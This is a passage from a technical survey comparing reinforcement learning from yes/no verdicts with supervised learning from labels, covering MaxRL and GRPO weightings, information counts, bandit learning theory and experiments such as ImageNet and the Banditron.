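Dividing by $K$ gives an unbiased estimate for the series cut at $T = G$. The average score of a right answer is $\nabla p / p$, because $\nabla p$ is the average of $r\,S$ over all answers and a fraction $p$ of them are right. This is the gradient of $\log p$. The group contains at least one right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, and otherwise the estimate is zero. So its average is

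$$\left(1-(1-p)^G\right)\frac{\nabla p}{p} = w_G(p)\,\nabla p$$

With REINFORCE, sampling more answers gives a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. With MaxRL, it also moves the objective closer to the log-likelihood.

The table compares the weights on a question the model gets right half the time with those on one it gets right one time in a hundred.

| Objective | Weight $w(p)$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.01$ | Ratio, hard to easy |
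|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 2 | 10.05 | 5.0 |
| MaxRL, $T = 2$ | $(1-(1-p)^2)/p$ | 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| MaxRL, $T = 16$ | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 2.00 | 14.85 | 7.4 |
| Log-likelihood | $1/p$ | 2 | 100 | 50 |

Sixteen terms reproduce the log-likelihood almost perfectly on the easier question but supply only 15% of its weight on the harder one, where two terms supply 2%. A weight cannot exceed $T$, so any method of this kind needs at least 100 answers to give a question a weight of 100. Reaching 90% of the log-likelihood's weight takes 230 answers at a pass rate of 1% and about 2,300 at 0.1%.

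The paper's recommended version of MaxRL also subtracts the average score of the whole group, which usually reduces noise, and skips groups with no right answer. Skipping these groups removes one term of the series, so the estimate is unbiased for $T = G - 1$. With two answers per group, only the first term remains, and MaxRL, GRPO and the leave-one-out estimator all give the same step.

### How the weights settle conflicts between questions

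The weights matter mainly because all questions share the same parameters, so a step that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose a step would raise the pass rate on the easier question from 50% to 52% and lower it on the harder one from 1% to 0.5%. Expected reward rises, because the average pass rate goes from 25.5% to 26.25%. The average log-likelihood falls, because halving a probability lowers its logarithm far more than a 4% relative gain raises it. The step also lowers GRPO's large-group objective and the 16-term series, but it raises the two-term series.

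*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) described, long before the current methods existed, how reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the probabilities of success while maximum likelihood maximises their product. In this example the sum rises from 0.51 to 0.525, but the product falls from 0.005 to 0.0026.

### When verdicts can replace labels

Binary feedback can match supervised learning exactly on average, but only if each question has one correct answer and the group of sampled answers is large enough to contain it nearly every time.

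In the four-option example, every right answer in a group is B, so averaging their scores gives B's score, which is the supervised gradient. Without the extra subtraction, MaxRL takes the supervised step whenever B appears in the group and skips the question whenever it doesn't. With a pass rate of 10%, a group of two includes B 19% of the time and a group of 16 includes it 81% of the time. At the same pass rate, REINFORCE takes a tenth of the supervised step on average, whatever the group size. In experiments training image classifiers on ImageNet, MaxRL came close to supervised learning once the groups were large enough.

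If a question has several correct answers, $\log p$ is the logarithm of their combined probability, whereas training on a label that names one of them would maximise the log-probability of that answer alone. Davis and Recht note that maximising $\log p$ is then no longer ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. It resembles supervised learning with several acceptable labels per example.

The difference can be large. Guu and colleagues trained a model to translate English instructions into short programs, and judged each program only by whether it produced the right result. They found at least 1,600 such programs per example on average, almost none of which captured what the instruction meant. Under both expected reward and log-likelihood, the successful programs share the push in proportion to their current probabilities. If a program that works by coincidence is 100 times as probable as the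 intended one, it gets about 99% of the push the two share, whereas a label naming the intended program would give the coincidental one none.

Likewise, for language models that write out their reasoning, maximising $\log p$ approximates supervised learning on final answers but not on worked solutions, because a flawed chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer still counts as a success.

### Whether likelihood is the right target

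*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) presents likelihood as the principled objective, for the same reasons it is the usual choice in ordinary classification. Its summary for general readers says that maximising the average success rate gives too little attention to hard problems, "where most of the learning lies". The paper reports better results with MaxRL than with expected reward or GRPO on mazes and mathematics problems.

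Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over the identity, $h(p) = p$. For a single question, every increasing $h$ has its maximum at the same point. This also holds across many questions if the model is expressive enough to answer all of them, because it then maximises any increasing $h$ by putting all its probability on correct answers. The choice of $h$ may still affect how training reaches that maximum. Davis and Recht compare the argument over methods to the one over logistic and hinge loss, two standard classification losses that lead to similar classifiers given enough data. They expect the best rescaling to depend on the task.

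The argument about a shared maximum is correct, but it depends heavily on the model being expressive enough. Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of question apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The log-likelihood is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, whereas expected reward is highest when it always answers A. GRPO's large-group objective is also highest when the model always answers A. If $p$ is the probability of answering A, $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and $\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$ add up to a constant, so the objective increases with $p$ because A is correct more often than B. The two-term series has the same maximum, but with 16 terms the best split is again about 70 to 30.

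Which model is better depends on how it is used. The model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while sampling from the 70/30 model gives a right answer only 58% of the time. With two attempts and a reliable checker, the 70/30 model solves 79% of the questions, and with enough attempts it solves them all, while the model that always answers A stays at 70%. If users see only one answer, the 70/30 model can give its most probable one and also be right 70% of the time. This favours likelihood as the training objective, at least when the trainers can draw enough samples to approximate it.

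Language models can distinguish questions far better than this, but they still reuse the same strategies across many of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a model that chooses among such shared strategies. It proves that, once the strategies are specialised enough, any update that raises the average pass rate must lower the pass rate on some question. In that case, $h$ determines which questions' pass rates fall.

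Unreliable verdicts are a reason to be wary of large weights. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, the model's measured pass rate on it will probably be close to zero, and the log-likelihood gives the most weight to such questions. Supervised learning has the same problem with wrong labels. The mean absolute error is a loss that adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the label. With one correct answer it equals $2(1-p)$, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives conditions under which wrong labels do not change a loss's best solution, and shows that this loss meets them.

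Mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels, but Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that it can perform poorly with deep networks on difficult datasets. They proposed losses between it and the log-likelihood. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) describes an earlier method that limits the influence of wrong labels by truncating the log-likelihood series that MaxRL also uses. Omitting terms is a shortcoming in MaxRL that more samples can repair, but it can help when labels are unreliable.

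In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) treats the strength of the weighting as a choice. The weight is $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma = 1$ gives the log-likelihood, and larger values give hard questions even more weight. In Zheng's analysis, the best $\gamma$ depends on how the trainers measure success, how readily each question's pass rate responds to training, and how noisy the estimates are, so the log-likelihood is not always the best choice. Experiments by Decugis and colleagues support this. On programming problems, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was highest with methods that concentrated on questions with pass rates between 25% and 40%. They also argue that no fixed weighting suits all of training, because the questions that remain unsolved late on are often faulty or too hard for the model.

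A larger weight also doesn't give the model more information about a hard question. When the pass rate $p$ is 1%, with 16 answers and one correct option, the ratio of squared signal to noise is 0.16 for REINFORCE and $(1-p)^{-16} - 1$, or 0.17, for MaxRL without the extra subtraction. MaxRL's average step on the question is almost 15 times as long as REINFORCE's, but the noise grows with it. With either method, 85% of groups contain no right answer to learn from.

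## How much less a yes/no verdict can teach, in theory

Counting the information in a yes/no verdict gives a limit on what any method can learn from it. A noisy gradient doesn't establish such a limit, because it might only mean that trainers are using their verdicts poorly. Learning theory uses similar counts to bound how many examples a learner needs and how many mistakes it makes.

### Counting bits

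Information theory measures a message by how much it surprises the receiver. A message that the receiver expected with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, a label naming that answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A "yes" carries just as much, but it comes only with probability $p$. A "no" comes the rest of the time and carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The average over the two is the entropy of the verdict:

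$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when the model is as likely to be right as wrong.

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and the model considers them equally likely. A label that gives the correct answer carries $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits. A "no" rules out one answer and carries 0.0014 bits. A verdict carries 0.0114 bits on average, counting the rare "yes", so the label carries about 870 times as much information as an average verdict. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of equally likely answers.

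| Pass rate | Bits in a label | Average bits in a verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0114 | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

The ratio is a little below $1/p$, and roughly $1/p$ judged answers were also needed to make the signal in the gradient as large as the noise. So most of the slowness at low pass rates comes from the yes/no verdicts rather than from REINFORCE.

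At pass rates above one half, the two formulas seem to favour the verdict. If a model gives an answer a probability of 90% and the answer is right, the label carries only 0.15 bits, while $H(0.9)$ is 0.47. But 0.15 bits is what the label carries when it confirms the model's favourite. One time in ten it names a different answer, and then it carries at least 3.3 bits. On average a label can't be worth less than a verdict, because anyone who has the label can work out the verdict. The exact relation is

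$$\text{average bits in the label} = H(p) + (1-p)\,R$$

where $R$ is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after a "no". With 1,000 equally likely answers, $R$ is 9.96 bits, so the verdict misses nearly everything. With two possible answers, $R$ is zero and the verdict is as good as the label.

These averages assume that the model's probabilities are reasonable. In the four-option example, where the model gave A 50%, B 10%, C 30% and D 10%, a verdict on A carries a full bit and a label only 1.69 bits on average. Yet after the verdict "A is wrong", the model's favourite became C, which is also wrong. An ideal learner with the same beliefs would have raised C even further, to 60%. The verdict ruled out A but did not correct the model's wrong beliefs about the remaining options.

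### From single answers to language models

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict each next token in an enormous amount of existing text, and the token that follows serves as the label. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information in these labels with that in yes/no verdicts.

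Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and a model that has learned from a lot of text gets perhaps 3 bits from each new token. As a rough check, the essay estimates that GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text, which would give it room to store about 3 bits per token.

With binary feedback, the model writes a whole chain of reasoning before it gets a verdict. The essay reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, the essay guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. It concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning offers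 a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

This comparison is per unit of computation. The gap per judged answer depends on the label the verdict replaces. A stored final answer that is an integer between 0 and 999 carries at most ten bits, while a written solution of 10,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, would carry 30,000.

The count also explains why nobody teaches a model language through verdicts alone. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a pass rate of about 0.00001, the last row of the table. It needs five tenfold improvements to reach near-certainty, and during the first four, each verdict carries less than half a bit. If each tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of training, verdicts provide little information for most of that training. Pretraining uses labels to get the model through this stage.

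### A test with a very small adapter

If verdicts carry so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains only two thin matrices for each weight matrix, whose product is added to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices and can be as low as 1.

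A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. The lab trained the model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. At one bit per verdict, the feedback contained at most 320,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit per adapter parameter. Training only the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. In a larger run with another model and harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full training had almost identical learning curves. The lab predicts that a small adapter could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million judged answers.

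In supervised training, small adapters kept pace with full training at first, then ran out of capacity and fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

The results match what the bits argument predicts, but they are a fairly weak test of it. They show that 3 million parameters are enough, but this may be for some other reason, such as the model needing only a simple change to make better use of abilities it already had. The supervised runs also used different data, on instruction following and worked reasoning, so the type of feedback was not the only difference. A sharper test would be to shrink the adapter until its capacity fell below the number of bits in the verdicts, and see whether learning suffered at the predicted point.

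### What the count leaves out

A count of bits sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from the feedback, but the model may learn less, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay notes. A reward for partial success could raise that limit. In principle, a reward written as a 32-bit number carries up to 32 bits, though according to the essay a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them.

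The ceiling also applies only to information from outside the model. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, every verdict came from comparing an answer with the same stored result, which was a few characters long. All the verdicts together could not provide more information than those characters contain, yet the model's test score doubled. In Go, the rules determine who has won a finished game, so a program that has the rules could in principle calculate everything the verdicts provide. Programs trained on such verdicts still became far stronger than any human player. Training can improve performance by making a model do reliably what it could work out slowly or does only occasionally, and a count of bits does not measure this gain.

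Some bits are also more useful than others. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mathematics problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in approach, word choice, spacing or punctuation. Many of the 30,000 bits in a written solution therefore specify which correct solution the author wrote. A verdict carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the solution is correct.

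Supporters of reinforcement learning can argue more broadly that predicting text is only loosely related to completing a task, so most of the gradient from pretraining is noise for that task. A little information about the right objective may then improve the model more at the task than a lot of information about a different one. This would explain why models sometimes improve greatly at a task within a few hundred training steps, and why the improvement can be confined to the kinds of task that trainers chose.

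This defence is compatible with the count, but it depends on the model already being close to the goal. Choosing the best of 1,000 strategies that a model already uses takes about ten bits, which verdicts can supply, but learning a language from nothing takes far more.

The essay similarly suggests that the missing information limits breadth, so that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the trained tasks but little ability outside them. Early Atari programs that learned one game usually got worse at learning another, whereas pretraining covers every subject people have written about. The hypothesis dates from October 2025, and the essay includes no experiment to test it.

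### The price of bandit information

Learning theorists count examples or mistakes directly, so they don't have to decide how much a bit is worth. They assume the learner has a set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class, and each rule (hypothesis) assigns one of $K$ possible answers to every question. The price of bandit information is the number of examples the learner needs, or mistakes it makes, with verdicts, divided by the same number with labels.

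A simple method shows why learning from yes/no verdicts should take around $K$ times as many examples as supervised learning. The learner guesses at random among the $K$ answers, keeps the questions it got right, and gives them to an ordinary supervised method. On average, one guess in $K$ is right. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) proves that this method needs at most about $3K$ times as many examples. It also shows that for some classes of rules, no method can do much better. If the class contains every possible rule, the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to search through the $K$ answers for each question separately.

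These results assume that the questions come at random from a fixed source. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2018) instead lets an adversary choose the questions and their answers, while the learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. If some hypothesis in the class always answers correctly, the number of mistakes the learner can guarantee not to exceed with yes/no feedback is at most $8K\log K$ times the number it could guarantee if it were shown the correct answers. For some classes, this ratio is at least $(K-1)/2$.

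The paper works out what this means for linear classifiers whose classes are separated by a clear margin. With labels, the perceptron, a standard method, makes at most $2D^2$ mistakes, where $D$ measures how narrow the margin is, so at most 200 when $D = 10$. With verdicts, 1,000 possible answers and the same $D$, an adversary can force any learner to make about 50,000 mistakes on average, provided the inputs have at least 100 dimensions.

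*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning from verdicts instead of labels multiplies the number of mistakes by at most a constant times $K$ if the learner chooses its answers partly at random. For learners that never randomise, the factor is about $K\log K$ in some classes. Randomising can at best halve the number of mistakes when learning from labels, but with verdicts it can reduce them by a factor of about $K$ in some classes.

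If no hypothesis is perfect, theorists count regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis. Daniely and Halbertal find that, ignoring logarithms, regret with verdicts is about $\sqrt K$ times as large as with labels. Regret grows with the square root of the number of questions $T$, so with verdicts it is about $\sqrt{KT}$, or $\sqrt{K/T}$ per question. Bringing the regret per question down to a given level therefore takes $K$ times as many questions with verdicts as with labels.

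### Why a small class lowers the price

Suppose a learner has a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is perfect. It rules out hypotheses as they prove wrong, and always gives the answer that has the most support among those that remain. When it makes a mistake and sees the right answer, it can rule out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, because the right answer had no more support than the one it gave. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes, where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses it started with.

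After a "no", the learner can discard only the hypotheses that supported its answer. If it always gives the most popular of the $K$ answers, each "no" removes at least $1/K$ of the remaining hypotheses, so it makes at most about $K \ln |H|$ mistakes. Each "no" also removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner can never make more than $|H|-1$ mistakes. The table gives these limits for 1,000 possible answers.

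| Hypotheses | Most mistakes with labels | Most mistakes with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | about 13,800 |
| $10^{12}$ | 39 | about 27,600 |

With 50 hypotheses, at most 50 of the 1,000 answers are worth trying on any given question, and the ratio between the two limits is about 10. With a million hypotheses, the ratio is about 700.

Erez and colleagues, in their work on the real price of bandit information, find a stronger effect when no hypothesis is perfect. Earlier proofs that regret must grow as $\sqrt{KT}$ relied on questions with many correct answers. If each question has only one, the best achievable regret is, up to logarithms, the smaller of

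$$|H| + \sqrt T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{KT\log|H|}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers and a million questions. With 500 hypotheses, the first expression is 1,500, not much above the 1,000 or so that labels would give, and the difference matters less as the number of questions grows. With a million hypotheses, the second expression is smaller but still at least 100,000, so the learner bears the full penalty of yes/no feedback. Having a single correct answer helps because a "yes" to one answer is also a "no" to all the others, which gives information about every hypothesis at once.

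A separate paper extends the good news to much larger classes, for a learner that only has to end up with a good rule and can make any number of mistakes on the way. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the error rate of the best hypothesis, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, after about

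$$\left(K^9 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

judged answers. Labels also require about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the price falls to a constant as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

The algorithm achieves this by choosing its guesses to limit the noise in its estimates. To estimate how often a hypothesis $h$ is right, the learner can weight each success by $1/W$, where $W$ is the probability with which it gave that answer. The noise in this estimate depends on the average of $1/W$ over the questions that $h$ gets right. With uniform guesses, $W$ is $1/K$ and the average can be as large as $K$. The algorithm instead makes half its guesses at random and draws the other half from a mixture of hypotheses, which it chooses to maximise the average of $\log W$ for the correct answers. At the maximum, giving more weight to any hypothesis cannot raise this average, so the corresponding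 derivative is at most zero. This implies that the average of $1/W$ is at most 2 for every hypothesis, however many answers there are.

The $K^9$ term comes from the labels the algorithm first collects, by guessing at random, to choose the mixture. With ten possible answers, $K^9$ is a billion, and with 1,000 it is $10^{27}$. Ignoring constants, the guarantee beats the simple method's $K/\varepsilon^2$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/K^4$, which for ten answers is one error in 10,000. The result settles what happens in the limit but is of little use with a realistic number of verdicts.

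The disadvantage of yes/no feedback disappears in this limit partly because labels become less effective too. When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to tell two similar error rates apart, whatever the feedback. If one is perfect, a learner given labels needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples, and the disadvantage of having to search through the answers reappears.

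For this last case, *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces $K$ with a more exact measure. It considers sets of questions in which the class still allows at least $N_i$ alternative answers to each question $i$, even when the learner knows the answers to all the others in the set. The difficulty of learning from labels depends on the number of such questions, but with verdicts it depends on the total number of alternatives, $N_1 + N_2 + \dots$, because the learner has to eliminate them one at a time. The largest total that a class allows is its bandit DS dimension, and the number of judged answers needed is this dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

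The total depends on how many answers the learner still has to consider. If a class leaves 20 questions open with three alternatives on each, the total is 60, even if there are 10,000 possible answers. The paper's algorithm therefore shortens its list of candidates in stages. It begins by guessing among all $K$ answers, learns to predict a list half as long that still contains the right one, guesses only within that list, and repeats until one answer is left.

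The logarithms in this result can hide a real increase in the number of judged answers needed when the allowed failure probability is very small. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) constructs a class of dimension $2n-1$ for which this number grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$ once that probability is small enough.

### Asking a more informative question

Everything so far assumes that the teacher answers only questions of the form "is it this one?" With 1,000 equally likely candidates, finding the right one this way takes about 500 questions on average and 999 at worst. Asking "is it in this half?" about the remaining candidates takes only ten questions, because each answer gives a full bit of information. Both are yes/no questions, so a verdict teaches little largely because of what is asked, not because the answer is a single bit.

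In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study learners that may ask whether the right answer belongs to a chosen set. Their example is a patient infected with one of $K$ species of bacteria. A drug that works against a known group of species tests the whole group at once. Telling $C$ candidates apart takes $C-1$ questions if each question tests a single answer, and at least $\log_2 C$ with any family of yes/no questions. Asking about a large set doesn't always help, since a set that contains every remaining candidate reveals nothing.

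In their setting, the learner may ask only one question about each example, so it can't find an answer by asking repeatedly about the same one. Instead, it asks about a randomly chosen set of candidates at each of many examples and trains a classifier to predict the responses. It then uses the classifier to halve the list of candidates for every example, including those it has never seen, and repeats the process with the shorter lists. If the available questions can always split the candidates fairly evenly, the number of examples needed is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

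Such questions can also be easier to answer. *Active Labeling*, by Cabannes, Bach and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph of a caracal, a wild cat that many people could not name. Most people could still say that it is a feline with tufted ears, and these two facts together identify it.

The same paper shows how to turn one such response into an unbiased gradient. The task is to predict a list of $m$ numbers, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the truth, so the gradient depends only on the direction from the prediction to the truth. The learner picks a random direction $U$, draws a boundary at right angles to $U$ through its current prediction, and asks which side the truth is on. It then moves its prediction along $U$ towards that side. A single step may be nearly at right angles to the correct direction, but the sideways parts cancel on average over the random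 choice of $U$, so the average step points at the truth.

When $m$ is 1, the question is whether the truth is higher or lower than the prediction. The answer gives the same gradient as a label would, because this loss ignores how far the truth is from the prediction. For larger $m$, Cabannes and colleagues prove that the error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ questions, and that no method can improve on this rate in general, even with full labels. Learning from verdicts is therefore worse only by a constant factor, but that factor may be large because the guaranteed error grows as $m^{3/2}$.

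REINFORCE is also unbiased, but its signal becomes very weak at low pass rates. The method here, by contrast, always draws the boundary through the current prediction in a random direction, so the two responses are equally likely however bad the prediction is. It needs answers with some geometry, such as prices or measurements. The nearest equivalent for a written answer is a question about a property, such as whether the contract is valid, which divides the possible answers into two groups without listing them.

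### When labels are the weaker signal

Labels lose much of their advantage when a question has many correct answers, because a label shows one correct answer but not which other answers are wrong. Joshi and colleagues study a learner that sees only correct demonstrations and has to produce any correct answer to new questions. In their simplest case, there are two hypotheses. Under the first, only the answer 0 is ever correct, and under the second, both 0 and 1 are. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which fits both hypotheses. A model that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations can copy them perfectly and still answer 1 to every question it hasn't seen. More demonstrations would never rule this out, but a single yes/no verdict on the answer 1 would.

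Limiting the model to simple behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model must choose with equal probability among all the answers its hypothesis counts as correct. The true hypothesis counts 101 answers as correct, a false one counts 100, and they share only the answer that the demonstrator always gives. The false hypothesis gives that answer a probability of 1/100, and the true one gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false hypothesis, however many demonstrations there are, and the model is wrong 99% of the time. A verdict on just one of the model's answers would almost certainly expose the mistake.

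The failure comes from maximum likelihood, since Joshi and colleagues give another method that learns from the same demonstrations. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose accepting hypotheses have the most total weight. It then sees the demonstrated answer, discards the hypotheses that reject it, and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. The weight of the true hypothesis doubles with every mistake, so $n$ hypotheses allow at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner when it has made one.

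Maximum likelihood works well if the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers also belongs to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumes much more than knowing roughly what makes an answer correct, because it requires a model of how every possible author would write a solution.

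## Experiments that hide the labels from the learner

Researchers can compare the two kinds of feedback on any dataset with known labels. They train one learner on the labels as usual. They hide the labels from a second learner and let it guess, and a program compares each guess with the hidden label and returns "right" or "wrong". Both learners can have the same questions, architecture and test, so any difference in results comes from the feedback or from the method that turns it into updates. Comparisons on language models are rarely this well controlled, because the supervised model usually trains on solutions that someone else wrote, while the other model trains on its own.

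Researchers call this supervised-to-bandit conversion. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) applied it to more than 500 datasets and reported each method's losses relative to supervised learning. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) still uses it, on four image datasets.

### Memorising one answer

The simplest version has only one question. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes training a small neural network to memorise a random number between 1 and N. An episode is one training example when the network learns from labels, or one judged answer when it learns from verdicts. The last column gives the information in a label divided by the average information in a verdict when all N answers are equally likely.

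| Possible answers | Episodes with labels | Episodes with verdicts | Ratio of episodes | Ratio of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 430 |

The two ratios are roughly similar. Random guessing finds the answer after N attempts on average, even without remembering wrong guesses, and the network needed more than that in all three cases. The author nevertheless takes a fitted curve, in which the number of verdicts grows as $N^{0.89}$, to mean that the network did slightly better than random search. The exponent is below 1 because the extra episodes are proportionally greatest when N is 10.

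The author also tried a graded reward that gave partial credit for near misses. This should carry more information than a yes or no, but the network needed 7,004 episodes with 10 possible answers, and with 100 possible answers it had not finished after 10,000 episodes. The author attributes this to the network getting stuck on answers that earned partial credit.

This is a toy experiment with ten runs per condition. In a version with language models, only 3 of 120 runs converged. A random number also gives the network nothing to generalise from, so the result mainly checks the arithmetic for a learner that starts with no knowledge.

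### A thousand guesses per image

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* includes a much larger test on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from random parameters, so its pass rate began at about 0.001. Every run used batches of 256 images and 20 passes through the training set. One network learned from the labels by minimising cross-entropy, which is equivalent to maximising the log-likelihood. The others sampled guesses from their own probabilities, received a 1 or a 0 for each, and were trained on this feedback with REINFORCE, GRPO or MaxRL, which divides by the number of right answers instead of the total number of answers.

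REINFORCE made almost no progress, no matter how many guesses it had per image, and its pass rate was still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps. GRPO improved with more guesses but remained well behind supervised learning. MaxRL came close to supervised learning with 1,024 or more guesses per image.

REINFORCE and MaxRL learned from the same kind of verdicts, so a lack of information can't explain why only one worked. At a pass rate of 0.001, REINFORCE's average step is a thousandth as long as the supervised one. The researchers tried learning rates up to 1.0, only ten times the rate they settled on, which is far too small an increase to make up the difference. They too attribute the failure to the tiny gradients, and add that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch. Many language models train with optimisers that rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients,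 which would partly offset the small gradients.

MaxRL's success depends on a very large number of yes/no verdicts. Even with 1,024 guesses per image, about 36% of the images get no "yes" in the first steps, so the network learns nothing from them. MaxRL comes close to supervised learning per training step but not per judged answer, because each step uses 262,144 verdicts where supervised learning uses 256 labels.

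The totals are further apart because supervised learning can reuse the same labels on every pass, while MaxRL samples new guesses each time. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, so 20 passes with 1,024 guesses per image require about 26 billion yes/no verdicts.

A learner could manage with far fewer verdicts, because once it gets a "yes" for an image, it knows the label and can stop asking. Trying the categories one by one would take about 500 guesses per image, or 640 million in total, a fortieth of the number MaxRL used. A learner that tried its most probable categories first would need fewer still as it improved. The researchers had no reason to limit the number of verdicts, since their program produced them with almost no computation. Their experiment shows that verdicts can replace labels when verdicts are this easy to produce, but it doesn't measure how few would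 be enough.

### The Banditron

*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) made an earlier comparison between a learner that sees only yes/no verdicts and the perceptron, which sees the right labels. The perceptron keeps a list of weights for each class. When it makes a mistake, it adds the input to the weights of the right class and subtracts it from those of the class it chose. The yes/no learner can't do this after a "no" because it isn't told which class was right.

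The Banditron algorithm usually answers with the class that has the highest score, but sometimes picks a class at random. Whatever it answers, it subtracts the input from the weights of the highest-scoring class. If the answer is right, it also divides the input by the probability with which it chose that answer and adds the result to the weights of the chosen class. The average update then equals the perceptron's.

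Individual updates are much noisier. With four classes and random guesses on 5% of inputs, a Banditron whose top-scoring class is wrong guesses the right class only one time in 80. When it does, it adds 80 times the input to that class's weights.

The researchers tested both algorithms on three datasets and used the best exploration rate they found for each:

- On a million artificial documents that a linear classifier can sort perfectly into nine classes, ten times as many examples reduced the perceptron's error rate tenfold and the Banditron's about 3.5-fold.
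- With 5% of the labels in such data made wrong, the perceptron ended with an error rate of 10% and the Banditron with 13%.
- On 673,768 Reuters news stories in four classes, the perceptron's error rate was 5.3% and the Banditron's 16.3%.

These error rates cover the whole run, including the Banditron's random guesses. On the Reuters stories, it guessed at random 5% of the time and would be wrong on three quarters of those guesses. That accounts for less than 4 points of the 11-point gap between the two algorithms, so most of the gap comes from slower learning. The Banditron's error rate was still falling at the end of the run, about as fast as the perceptron's.

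For learning from yes/no verdicts on noisy data, Kakade and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows the number of extra mistakes to grow as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ examples. They conjectured that $\sqrt T$ was possible, but left open whether an efficient algorithm could improve on their guarantee. For a million examples, ignoring constants, the two rates give 10,000 and 1,000 extra mistakes. In 2011, *Newtron* gave an efficient algorithm that achieves $\sqrt T$ when regret is measured with a form of log-loss.

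Later work also moved beyond linear classifiers. In *Online Multiclass Boosting with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang, Jung and Tewari (2018) adapted boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, to learn from yes/no verdicts. They proved that the error bounds eventually match those for learning from labels, though reaching them takes more examples.

### Learning from another system's guesses

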